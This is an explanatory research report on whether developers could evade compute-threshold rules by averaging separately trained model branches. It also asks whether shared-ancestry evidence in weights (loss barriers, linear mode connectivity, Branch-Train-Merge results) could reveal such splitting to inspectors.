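# Shared ancestry in merged AI models as evidence of coordinated training

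## Splitting a training run into separate models, and the trace it might leave

Weight averaging combines several AI models into one by taking the mean of the numbers they consist of. Some laws and proposed treaties apply to a model only if its training used more than a set amount of computation. A developer could train several models that each stay under the limit, then average them. But averaging usually works only if the models started as copies of the same partly trained model, and such copies may remain similar in ways that an inspector could measure. Those similarities might be evidence that a developer had split up a larger training effort.

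### Weights, training and checkpoints

A neural network is a long series of simple calculations that use adjustable numbers called weights. The language models behind chatbots have billions of weights, and the biggest have over a trillion. The weights and the network's architecture (how the calculations are arranged) together determine how the model responds to any input, so copying the file of weights in effect copies the model.

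Training sets the network's weights. A training program feeds the network a batch of text, measures how far off its predictions were, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would have reduced the error, and moves each weight a small step in that direction. It repeats this many thousands of times, each time with the next batch.

The measure of error is the loss. A language model reads a text and gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The loss is the average, over the whole text, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

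loss = −(1/T) × [ln p(token 1) + ln p(token 2) + … + ln p(token T)]

Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. It is the number of equally likely options that would leave the same uncertainty, and lower is better for both measures. A network that assigns equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 has a loss of about 10.8 and a perplexity of 50,000. A loss of 2 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.4.

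Before any training the weights are random numbers, and this starting state is the network's random initialisation. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one moment in training. Developers save checkpoints routinely, so that a hardware failure costs them some hours of work and not the whole run. A seed checkpoint is a partly or fully trained checkpoint that a developer copies so that several branches can start from it, and a branch is one such copy that trains further on its own, without exchanging data with the others. (A random seed is something else: the number that programmers feed to a random number generator to get the same random initialisation twice.)

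Two models can have a common ancestor because they started from the same random initialisation or because they branched from the same seed checkpoint. Models that share only an initialisation and diverge at the first training step have no learning in common, whereas branches of a seed checkpoint share everything the network learned up to the split, which may represent months of computing. Models are independent in this sense if they started from separately drawn random initialisations, even if the developer trains them on the same data and they end up behaving much alike.

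### The averaging formula

Write θ₁ for the full list of weights in the first model, θ₂ for the list in the second, and so on up to θₙ. The merged model is then

θ_merged = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + wₙθₙ, with w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = 1

The w's are coefficients that set how much each model contributes. If two models each have a coefficient of 0.5, a weight that is 0.2 in one and 0.6 in the other becomes 0.4 in the merged model. The models need the same architecture so that each weight in one has a counterpart in the others. The merged model is the same size as each of the original models.

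Averaging also takes very little computation. Merging four models of 100 billion weights each takes fewer than 10^12 arithmetic operations, about a trillionth of what it takes to train even one of them at the scales that regulators care about. A rule that counted only the computation used in the final step would therefore miss nearly all of the total. Averaging can also fail, producing a model that predicts text no better than the random initialisation did.

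### Compute thresholds

Regulators measure training computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a rule applies. Such a threshold is attractive because a developer can estimate the computation before training begins, whereas nobody can reliably predict a new model's capabilities.

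The European Union's AI Act sets the figure at 10^25 FLOP. Article 51 presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" once the cumulative computation behind it exceeds that amount, according to the law firm Freshfields. The provider must then notify the European Commission, sometimes before training has finished, and the model is classed as having "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. The Commission can revise the threshold. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission's powers to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers took effect on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Legislators amended the Act during 2026, according to the European Parliament's implementation timeline, *AI Act* (2025). *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman,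 2026), a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, still gave the figure as 10^25 in May 2026.

California's threshold is ten times higher. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), signed by Governor Gavin Newsom in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning "or other material modifications", according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Developers of these models must publish safety information and report incidents, and those with large annual revenues have the heaviest duties, according to the National Law Review.

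The strictest of the three examples is a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval from inspectors, and smaller runs would not. For further training of existing models, the ban would start at 10^23. Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet. Other treaty drafts put the line anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25, according to the survey *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025).

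### How the pieces add up

A standard estimate puts the compute of a training run at 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion weights on 3.3 trillion tokens, keeps the result as a seed checkpoint and makes four copies. Each branch then trains on another 6.7 trillion tokens of its own. Any one branch, traced back to its random initialisation, has gone through 10 trillion tokens at a cost of 6 × 10^24 FLOP, comfortably below the European threshold. The whole effort, with the seed checkpoint counted once, took 30 trillion tokens and 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is nearly double the threshold. (This is a sum of operations. The averaged model may well be weaker than a model from one unbroken run of the same total.)

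Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, the cumulative figure is the one that counts in the EU. When a provider makes a model by merging or averaging weights, or initialises it from existing weights, the compute used to produce those weights counts towards the new model's total. The four branches above would therefore yield a model of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The guidelines exclude some compute, including that used to train a parent model used in distillation, a method in which one model learns from another's outputs.

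SB 53 is less clear. Its wording fits a single model that a developer trains in an original run and then improves through modifications. In the example, it clearly covers the seed checkpoint and any one branch, but a court could decide either way on the other three. The answer depends on whether averaging them in is a "material modification" and, if so, whether the compute for that modification means only the trivial arithmetic of the merge or all the training behind it.

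The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a similar gap in its definitions. It defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters by gradient-based or other search or learning methods. Averaging parameters does not optimise them, so the merge is probably not a training run, and no clause adds up the compute of the runs behind a merged model. Other clauses would still cover most such schemes. A developer would have to report every run above 10^22 FLOP in advance, with all its code and data, and could use only techniques from an approved list. The draft also restricts research into distributed training that could escape monitoring and into methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds". A developer who kept every branch below the reporting threshold would need more than a hundred branches to exceed 10^24 FLOP in total. On a strict reading, each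 branch might even count as post-training, because it continues from an already trained model, and would then be subject to the lower limit of 10^23 FLOP.

The counting rule exists in Europe, and drafters elsewhere could copy it in a sentence, but applying it is harder. The Commission lets providers estimate their own totals from the hardware they used or from the model's architecture, and asks for accuracy within 30%. That margin is small compared with the gap between 6 × 10^24 and 1.8 × 10^25. But both methods work only if the provider discloses which runs went into the model. A provider that presents one branch's history as the history of the merged model would report a figure that looks ordinary. The EU's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* discusses checking undeclared training runs as a separate challenge.

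### What inspectors can prove after finding one site

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, list "compute structuring" among the risks of new training methods. The phrase echoes financial structuring, in which someone splits a large payment into sums too small for a bank to report. Rahman makes the comparison explicitly, and his paper is the fullest study so far of how compute structuring might work physically.

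He studies distributed training, in which many small computing sites train one model together over ordinary internet connections. He concludes that sites too small to need registration under any current or proposed rule could jointly pass all three thresholds described above. Most relevant here, he remarks briefly in his introduction that a regulator that has found one of these sites may still be unable to prove that it belongs to a larger operation. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a summary that preceded the paper by some weeks, makes the same point from the operator's side. The draft treaty already forbids such networks, but the operator of a small site could simply deny doing anything prohibited.

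Rahman is more hopeful towards the end of the paper, where he writes that physical inspection of a single site can yield evidence that exposes the rest. This is compatible with his earlier statement, since an inspection may or may not yield such evidence, but he does not specify what that evidence would be. He recommends registries of AI chips, rewards for whistleblowers, limits on unregistered hardware, scrutiny of purchases and inspections at short notice. These measures would help to find sites and the people who run them.

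Coordination is even harder to detect if the pieces are branches in the strict sense. In the simplest method Rahman reviews, each site trains its own copy of the model for a set number of steps, the sites average their copies, and the cycle repeats. Branches are the limiting case, in which the sites average only once, at the end of training. Until then they have no reason to communicate, so there is no traffic between them to trace. Each site holds what looks like a separate, smaller and lawful training run. Apart from documents and witnesses, the weights are about the only thing that could link one site to another.

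### The argument in three claims

The case for using weights as evidence rests on three claims.

1. Averaging needs a common ancestor. A developer who plans to merge several models has to start them from one checkpoint.
2. Inspectors can detect a common ancestor by comparing the weights of two models.
3. A detected ancestor shows that the people who trained the two models were working together.

Rahman uses an analogy to explain why models might need a shared ancestor to be merged. Each possible setting of the weights is a place in a landscape, and the loss is the height at that place. Two copies of a model may descend into parallel valleys with a hill between them, so that the midpoint between the copies lies on the hill. Researchers call the height of that hill the loss barrier. If developers could get around it and merge independent models, they could split a run without leaving a shared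 ancestor, and an inspection that found none would be very weak evidence that no run had been split.

A statistical test of lineage would have to detect what remains of the seed checkpoint after each branch has trained for a long time on its own data. It would also have to avoid flagging independent models as related merely because they have the same architecture and similar training data.

The claim about coordination looks like the weakest of the three, because most models with a common ancestor have nothing to do with averaging, even if all averaged models have one. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and retrain them, so two unconnected developers can hold branches of the same checkpoint. Scher and colleagues put the number of models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP at between 50 and 100 in mid-2025, and expect many of them to be openly available. A match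 would be stronger evidence of coordination if developers had to declare their seed checkpoints in advance, since inspectors could then set aside the known and innocent ancestors.

None of the closest proposals makes a similar argument. The draft treaty has no clause on merging weights or shared ancestry, and none of Rahman's countermeasures involves examining a model's weights. The Commission's guidelines mention weight averaging, but only as one item in a total that the provider calculates itself. The treaty would still give inspectors the material needed for such an argument. Its technical body could demand checkpoints during training as well as the finished model for every run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, so it would hold weights that rival developers would never show each other. The draft provides for testing what those models can do, but not for comparing them with one another.

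## Why averaging two networks fails unless they share early training

A network with only two hidden units is enough to show how averaging goes wrong. A hidden unit adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and applies a fixed function to the total. In this example the function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero. Network A computes the absolute value of a number x:

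A(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|

The input weights are (1, −1), and the output weights, which multiply the units' results before the network adds them up, are (1, 1). If x is 3, the first unit outputs 3 and the second outputs 0. If x is −3, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 3.

Network B has the same two units in the opposite order. Its input weights are (−1, 1), its output weights are (1, 1), and it also computes |x|. But the average of A and B has input weights (0, 0), so it outputs zero for every x. Swapping B's units back before averaging makes its weights identical to A's, so the average computes |x|.

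The error is smaller when the two networks are averaged in unequal shares. If B contributes a share α and A contributes 1 − α, the input weights are 1 − 2α and −(1 − 2α), and the merged network computes |1 − 2α| × |x|. Every output is a fifth too small with 10% of B, half what it should be with 25%, and zero with 50%.

### Equivalent orderings

The order of the hidden units makes no difference to what a network computes, but averaging matches weights up by position. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, write a network with one hidden layer as

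f(x) = W₂ η(W₁x)

where W₁ holds the input weights, W₂ holds the output weights and η is ReLU or a similar function that acts on each unit separately. Let P be a matrix that puts the units in a new order, and Pᵀ the matrix that restores the old one. Replace W₁ with PW₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ. Since η does the same thing to every unit, it doesn't matter whether the reordering comes before or after it, so

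W₂Pᵀ η(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀP η(W₁x) = W₂ η(W₁x)

The weights have moved and the outputs are unchanged for every input. A change of this kind is a weight symmetry.

A layer with h hidden units has h! (h factorial) orderings, which is 2 when h is 2, about 3.6 million when h is 10, and about 10^375 when h is 200. Each hidden layer can be reordered independently, so the counts multiply across layers. In transformers, the architecture behind language models, the parallel components called attention heads can be reordered in the same way. Other symmetries leave a network's output unchanged, such as doubling a ReLU unit's input weights and halving its output weights, or flipping the signs of both in a unit that uses tanh, a function common in older networks. Researchers have long known about such symmetries. Bürgin and colleagues cite a 1990 paper by Hecht-Nielsen, and *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural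 Network Error Surfaces*, another early paper, described the reorderings and sign flips of tanh networks as a mathematical group.

Training does not favour any particular ordering of the hidden units in a layer, because their initial weights all come from the same distribution and the training arithmetic treats them alike. Which unit ends up responding to which pattern therefore depends on the random initialisation. Even if two independent runs learned exactly the same set of patterns, they would settle on the same ordering of a 200-unit layer only about once in 10^375 attempts.

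*Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (2019) constructs paths between such equivalent networks on which the weights of two units become equal and then swap. In the |x| example, the weights are equal at the midpoint, where both units have an input weight of 0 and an output weight of 1, so the network effectively has one fewer unit.

Independently trained networks can sometimes be averaged if their units are made distinguishable. Bürgin and colleagues study networks in which some weights are fixed at random constants, the same in every run, and the rest are trained from separately drawn random weights. Unit 7 then differs from unit 8 before training starts, so the same unit can take on the same role in independent runs, and averaging works without any reordering. The method can fail when a layer's inputs are strongly correlated, because a unit that lacks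 one input can reconstruct it from the others, which leaves the units interchangeable in practice. When it works, it is an exception to the rule that averaging needs a common ancestor, although the models do share their fixed constants.

### The loss barrier

To measure how badly an average fails, researchers evaluate the loss L at points along the straight line between two models' weights, θ_A and θ_B. The loss barrier, as Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, define it, is

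barrier = max over α from 0 to 1 of L((1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B) − ½[L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)]

In words, it is the loss at the worst point on the line minus the average loss of the two models at the ends. The worst point is usually close to the middle. For the |x| networks, with squared error as the loss, both ends have a loss of zero and the midpoint has a loss equal to the mean of x², the same as a network that always outputs zero.

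Two models have linear mode connectivity if the barrier between them is close to zero. A "mode" is a low-loss solution found by training. The cutoff for "close to zero" is a convention. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) made the term standard. It used the percentage of images a network misclassifies instead of the loss, and counted a rise of less than two percentage points as no barrier.

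Even when an equal mix of two networks performs badly, a mix made mostly of one of them can lose little accuracy. Kiss and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet-20s, a type of image classifier with 20 layers, from separate random initialisations, in a version 16 times wider than normal. Mixing 10% of one network into another, without matching their units, lowered accuracy by only 0.07 percentage points on average, well within the variation between pairs. But moving the weights the same distance in a random direction also had hardly any effect, so the unrelated network seems to have contributed nothing. They saw a gain, of about 0.18 points, only after reordering the second network's units to match the first's. The fact that a merged model works is therefore weak evidence about the ancestry of any network mixed in with a small coefficient.

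### Copying a network partway through training

Reordering explains why independent models average badly. It doesn't tell us how much training two models must share before they average well. Frankle and colleagues measured this with a procedure they call instability analysis:

1. Train a network from its random initialisation for k steps.
2. Make two copies of the weights at that point.
3. Train both copies to the end on the same dataset, but with the images in different random orders and with different random alterations, such as crops.
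4. Average the two finished networks in 30 different proportions and record the error of each mixture.
5. Repeat for other values of k.

The copies share only a random initialisation when k = 0, and they are the same finished network when k is the last step, so the barrier there is zero by definition. The important result is how early the barrier disappears. Frankle and colleagues ran the procedure on five standard architectures, averaging each result over nine combinations of initialisation and data order.

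| Network | Images | Barrier disappears after | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0 steps | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 (small pictures, 10 classes) | 1,000 steps | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 2,000 steps | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 28 epochs | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 18 epochs | 20% |

(An epoch is one pass through the training images.)

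When the copies shared only an initialisation, the error of every network except LeNet rose to the level of random guessing somewhere on the line between them. For CIFAR-10 that level is 90%, while the ResNet-20 copies themselves misclassified only about 8% of the images. LeNet, the smallest network in the table with 266,000 weights, saw its error rise by less than one percentage point.

Frankle and colleagues tested whether a late split shrinks the barrier only because the copies have less time to drift apart. They gave both copies a full-length training run after the split, however late it came, and restarted the learning rate schedule (the plan for how large each step should be). For ResNet-20 and VGG-16, the results were indistinguishable from the original ones. In this experiment at least, a shared phase of 3% was enough to keep two full-length branches compatible. This matters for splitting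 a large training effort, because most of the computation would come after the branching.

The percentages in the table are less firm than they look. They come from images held out of training. On the training images, ResNet-50 stabilised later, and Inception-v3 did not stabilise at any of the branching points tested. The results are also from 2020 and cover image classifiers, the largest of which are far smaller than a current language model. Both copies always trained on the same images, whereas a developer who split a training run would more likely give each branch different data.

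### Earlier experiments with handwritten digits

The idea that a common starting point makes averaging work predates the 2020 paper. Researchers at Google found it while developing federated learning, in which many phones train copies of a model on their users' data and send only the updated weights to a server. The server averages the weights and sends out the result for another round. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* that the average of two neural networks can be arbitrarily bad, so this method could have failed at the first attempt.

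They tested it on a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 200 units each. They trained two networks for 240 steps each on separate sets of 600 images, then measured the loss of various mixtures on the full MNIST training set. When the networks started from different random initialisations, mixtures near the middle were far worse than either parent. When they started from the same random initialisation, the half-and-half average was much better than either parent, presumably because it benefited from both sets of images.

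McMahan and colleagues mention earlier work on averaging in speech recognition, and *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1996 paper by Utans on averaging networks from different runs. The comparison between separate and shared initialisations may well have been new in 2016, but it was easy to overlook in a paper about phones. Frankle and colleagues cited a 2019 experiment by Nagarajan and Kolter as the only existing example of linear mode connectivity. That experiment also used networks with a shared initialisation and separate sets of MNIST digits, so McMahan and colleagues had published much the same result three years earlier.

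The table above shows that a shared random initialisation is not enough for larger networks and harder tasks, although the digit experiments alone suggest that it is. Federated learning avoids the problem because each round starts from the latest average, which after a few rounds is a partly trained checkpoint. A developer who averages only once, at the end, doesn't have this advantage. Even without a barrier, the gain can be small. McMahan and colleagues note that for simpler, convex problems, where the loss has a single valley, a one-off average is in the worst case no better than a model one participant could have trained alone.

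### Why a shared random initialisation is usually not enough

If reordered units explain why averaging fails, it is odd that it also fails for two networks with the same initialisation. If the random initialisation determines which role each unit takes on, both networks should develop their units in the same order, and averaging them should work.

Kwok and colleagues studied those first steps by removing every source of randomness from training, so that two copies of a network would stay identical. Then they changed one copy's weights at a chosen moment, trained both copies to the end on the same data in the same order, and measured the barrier between them. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a change at the start of just 0.01% of the weights' initial scale produced a large barrier, as did changing a single weight. The same change produced a much smaller barrier when made after 0.5% of training.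 By the halfway point, only a very large change, about 10% of the initial scale, produced any barrier.

The 0.5% figure is consistent with the 3% that Frankle and colleagues found for the same type of network. Kwok and colleagues disturbed the network only once, whereas a copy trained on the data in a different order is disturbed again at every step. Their result is therefore best read as a lower limit on how sensitive ordinary training is.

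They also tried reordering the units of one copy to match the other, but this didn't lower the barrier. They concede that a better matching method might succeed, but think this unlikely because the method they used does reduce barriers between networks with different initialisations. They also found that the copies' internal activity differed, even by a measure that ignores the order of units. It is more likely that the two copies learned different things. Averaging therefore faces two separate obstacles. Independent models have their units in different orders, and early training is so sensitive that even models with identical initial weights can develop in different directions.

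A longer warm-up (the period at the start of training when the steps are small), larger batches and a wider, shallower network all made the ResNets a little more stable. Adam, the kind of optimiser most language models use, made them less stable. Even a wide network with a long warm-up still had barriers when the disturbance came at initialisation. The networks in the digit experiments were shallow, which may be part of the reason they didn't need shared training.

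What exactly settles in the early phase is less clear. One candidate is the strongest components of the weight matrices. Any weight matrix is a sum of simple components, each with a direction and a strength, and in trained networks the strongest ones have most of the effect on the output. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment that disturbed the components that would later become the strongest, long before they had settled. As the disturbances grew, the finished networks' strongest directions stopped agreeing, and a barrier appeared between the networks at the same time. Averaging preserves these components if two branches share them, but otherwise weakens or cancels them, much as it cancelled the input weights in the |x| example. This explanation, which the paper offers as speculation, would account for both why shared training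 is needed and why a small amount of it can be enough.

### Evidence from language models

Nothing as complete as the 2020 table seems to exist for language models. In tests of Branch-Train-Merge, a method that trains language models as separate branches, averaging failed without the shared first phase. A recent survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), calls a shared pretrained checkpoint the most important single factor behind linear mode connectivity in these models. But the survey mostly covers fine-tuning, a short further round of training on a specific task after the main training is finished, so it leaves open how early in the main training a developer could branch.

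*Learned, Then Lost* (Speck and Shepard, 2026) comes closest to answering this, although it studied how much a single training example changes the finished model. Speck and Shepard trained 32 copies of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on 2.5 billion tokens each. The copies formed eight groups of four, and those in each group shared a random initialisation and data order. All four runs in a group were identical until step 200 of 9,536, about 2% of the way through training. At that step, three of them received a different piece of text in one of the batch's 256 rows. All four then trained on the same data again.

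At the end of training, the barrier averaged 0.15 between a changed run and its unchanged twin, and 4.93 between runs with different initialisations and data orders. Each model alone had a loss of about 3.2, or a perplexity of about 25. Averaging a changed run with its twin gave a perplexity of about 28 at the worst point on the line between them. Averaging two unrelated models raised the loss to about 8.1, a perplexity of roughly 3,300. The resulting model is useless, though still better than random guessing among 50,000 tokens.

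By 2% of training, this small model was apparently most of the way to being stable. I would not call it strictly stable, since the barrier of 0.15 is well above zero, and a developer would be unlikely to want an average with a perplexity 16% higher than that of either network. The disturbance was also about as mild as possible. Branches trained on different data from step 200 onwards would probably have a larger barrier. Speck and Shepard tested only one branching point, so we cannot tell from their experiment when, if ever, the barrier would have reached zero.

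Other work suggests that a language model may not stay stable after it first settles. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, trained a model of 77 million weights for 5,000 steps and slightly disturbed its weights at various checkpoints. A relative change of 10^−5 at step 2,000 altered the model's most likely next token in 35.7% of cases after 200 more steps, although its loss hardly moved. From step 4,000, the effect was slight. Runs with other random seeds had sensitive periods at steps 1,500 and 3,500 (30% and 70% of the way through training). These periods came far later than the unstable phase of the small image classifiers.

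Liu and colleagues got similar effects by disturbing the optimiser's state, the running record of past gradients that Adam uses to compute each step, while leaving the weights unchanged. Two branches can therefore diverge from identical weights if the developer doesn't also copy that record. In a larger model, OLMo-1B, only about 2.3% of predictions changed. Liu and colleagues measured predictions and distances between weights but not barriers, so their models might still have averaged well.

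More shared training does not always make averaging easier, either. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned copies of BERT, an older language model, from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of its main training. On two of the five tasks, the most heavily trained checkpoint gave the largest barriers. They saw a similar pattern in OLMo models fine-tuned on mathematics problems. They guess that very long training makes a model brittle.

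### What "the same basin" means

Researchers often say that two models average well because they lie in the same basin. This is Rahman's picture of valleys and hills again, which is useful if not relied on too heavily.

Low-loss curves often connect the separate basins of independently trained networks, as *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) explains. These curves don't make averaging work, because the average of two models lies on the straight line between them. Loss typically stays low along that line only if the models shared early training or their units have been reordered. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) applies existing methods for finding such a reordering to independently trained language models. However, Kiss and colleagues report that for ResNet-20s of normal width, the loss barrier stays large even after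 reordering.

Models in one basin can still be far apart. In Speck and Shepard's experiment, the weights of a changed run and its twin were 44% as far apart as those of unrelated runs, but the barrier between them was 3% as high. In the language models that Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned, distance and barrier had little or no correlation. Two networks with no barrier between them can also give different answers to individual questions.

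The curvature of the loss, meaning how steeply it rises when the weights move off the line, can also vary along a low-loss line. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) measured this by repeating the branching experiment with ResNet-110, a deeper network. As in 2020, the loss between the copies varied less when they branched later. But the curvature still varied, and for late branching it varied more than the loss did. Two points in the same basin can therefore differ in how well they tolerate further changes to the weights.

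Testing models in pairs is not enough to show that more than two can be merged well. Kwok and colleagues use "basin" for a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. A barrier between two models shows that they don't share a basin, but finding no barrier doesn't prove that they do, because the test covers only the line between them. Kwok and colleagues say openly that they assume the region is convex. With three branches, the equal average lies inside the triangle between them, which the three pairwise tests don't cover. A developer who merged four branches, as in the example of the 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP model, could find no barrier between any two of them and still get a poor model from averaging all four.

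## How much shared training merging has needed in practice

The image classifiers that Frankle and colleagues tested had to share between 0 and 20% of their training before two copies could be averaged without a barrier. *Branch-Train-Merge* (Li, Gururangan and colleagues, 2022) measured how much of a fixed amount of compute a developer should use for the shared phase to get the best combined model, using small language models.

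In ordinary training, all the chips exchange updates at every step, which takes fast and expensive links between them. Li and colleagues wanted to train parts of a system without that exchange. They were not thinking of compute thresholds, but their procedure is close to what a developer would do to split up a run.

### Branch-Train-Merge

The basic version has four steps:

1. **Seed phase.** Train one model on a mixture of all the data.
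2. **Branching.** Make k copies of the resulting checkpoint. In the main experiments k was 8.
3. **Separate training.** Train each copy on one domain, such as court opinions or web text, without any communication between the copies. Each copy becomes an "expert" in its domain.
4. **Merging.** Add the trained experts to a collection that can be used as one system.

Li and colleagues did this with models of 125 million to 1.3 billion weights. For comparison, they trained an ordinary model of each size on all eight domains with the same total compute. In the main experiments, the seed phase used half of the compute and the eight experts split the other half equally. Each expert's training, including the seed phase, therefore used 1/2 + 1/16 of the total, or about 56%.

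The experts stay separate until someone uses them, so "merging" is a slightly misleading name for the last step. One option is then to run the experts together and take a weighted mean of their probabilities for the next token. An expert counts for more if it predicted the text so far well, since the text probably comes from its domain. The other option is to average the experts' weights into one model.

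Only averaging strictly needs the seed phase. Li and colleagues also trained experts from a shared random initialisation, without a seed phase. When they ran the 1.3-billion-weight experts together, perplexity on the training domains was 13.3, against 13.0 with a seed phase. The gap was wider on eight domains that no expert had trained on, at 17.8 against 16.3. In tests on the two smallest sizes, averaging experts without a seed phase gave perplexity in the thousands. A common random initialisation was not enough for averaging these language models, although it was enough for McMahan and colleagues' digit classifiers.

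### How much the average pooled

These are the perplexities of the 1.3-billion-weight models on the training domains, where lower is better:

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, same total compute | 14.2 |
| Average of the eight experts, equal coefficients | 18.0 |
| Best single expert for each domain | 13.8 |
| Average of the experts, weighted by domain | 13.4 |
| Experts run together | 13.0 |

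A developer who splits a run presumably wants one model that is good at everything. The equal average is the closest to that in the table, and it did clearly worse than the ordinary model. The pattern was similar at the other sizes. The equal average's perplexity was 22 to 29% higher than the ordinary model's at 350 million weights and above, and more than twice as high at 125 million.

The domain-weighted average looks much better, but the figure of 13.4 comes from a different mixture for each domain, not a single model. Li and colleagues estimated the coefficients separately for each domain from a sample of its text. The weighted average's loss is about 0.06 lower than the ordinary model's, and using the best single expert for each domain achieves half of that reduction. Mixing in the other experts adds the remaining 0.03, so averaging did combine some of what the experts had learned, but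 not much considering that the branches had used half of the compute.

These results are from 2022 and come from models that are tiny by current standards. The branches also had deliberately different data, which probably made averaging harder. Li and colleagues also tried dividing the data at random, but they report results only for combining those models' predictions, not for averaging the models. At 1.3 billion weights, the perplexity was 17.4, worse than the ordinary model's. They suspect that models trained on random portions of the same data make the same mistakes, so combining their predictions corrects little.

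### The best share for the seed phase

Li and colleagues then varied the seed phase's share of a fixed compute budget, again with the two smallest sizes. When the experts were run together, the best share was about 40–60%, though anything from 20 to 80% worked about as well. Even 10% gave strong gains over both no seed phase and an ordinary model. Averaging the experts worked best with about 60–70% of the compute in the seed phase.

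That range depends on model size and on the test. On the unfamiliar domains, the 125-million-weight model needed a share of 60% or more, while the best range for the 350-million-weight model began at about 40%. Both sizes needed less on the training domains. The best share may well keep falling as models grow, but two sizes are too few to show this.

Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) offer some support for a falling share in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*. They trained models of up to 2.7 billion weights and fitted a formula that predicts loss from the amounts of shared and separate training. The formula implies that, with a larger total budget, the best seed phase is longer in tokens but smaller as a share. However, they used a program to send each document to the one branch that suited it instead of averaging the branches, so the branches could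 diverge freely. Nobody seems to have fitted such a formula for averaging.

The 60% share is consistent with the previous section's experiments, in which barriers largely disappeared after 2 or 3% of training. Those experiments tested how early two copies can separate and still average without harm, while Li and colleagues looked for the division of compute that gives the best merged model when the branches specialise in different domains. A seed phase long enough to make averaging possible can still be too short to make the best use of the compute.

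### What developers average now

Averaging weights has since become a routine part of building language models. Usually, though, the developer averages successive checkpoints from a single run, so the training never splits into separate branches.

*Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed team, gives the most detailed account. For a model with 100 billion weights (of which it uses 10 billion for any one token), averaging checkpoints raised the score on a set of programming problems from 54.3 to 61.6. The best spacing between checkpoints increased with model size, from about 4 billion tokens for the smallest model to about 80 billion for this one. Wide spacing did harm early in a run. At 204 billion tokens, averages of a smaller model's checkpoints were worse than its latest checkpoint alone if the checkpoints were 16 or 32 billion tokens apart.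 Those averages included checkpoints from roughly the first 50 billion tokens of training, when the weights were still changing quickly.

These averages work because a training run zigzags. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Extra-Merge*, evaluated points on the line between checkpoints 500 steps apart in a run of GPT-2 and found that the loss was lower at the midpoint than at either end. They picture the run as bouncing between the walls of a valley while moving slowly along the floor, so an average of several positions lies closer to the floor.

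Developers differ in how much of a training run they average over. The base model in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) is an average of the last six checkpoints, which span about 8 billion tokens, while the one in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) averages over a window of 500 billion tokens. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) tested 22 merged checkpoints and did not find merging to be a decisive improvement. Averaging checkpoints from one run does not evade a compute threshold, because the compute used to reach the last checkpoint already includes the compute used for the earlier ones. An averaged model is therefore not suspicious in itself.

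Averages of true branches are also common, but mostly at the end of training. In 2022 Wortsman and colleagues introduced "model soups", averages of models fine-tuned from one checkpoint with different settings, according to *Trajectory Soup* (Huang, Tian and colleagues, 2026). The makers of the open model OLMo 2 applied the idea to mid-training, a stage between the main pretraining and fine-tuning in which a model trains on selected, higher-quality data. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the versions with 13 and 32 billion weights are each an average of four branches, three trained on 100 billion tokens and one on 300 billion. The smallest version had 4 trillion tokens of pretraining and then 50 billion of mid-training, according to *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), so separate mid-training runs share nearly 99% of their history.

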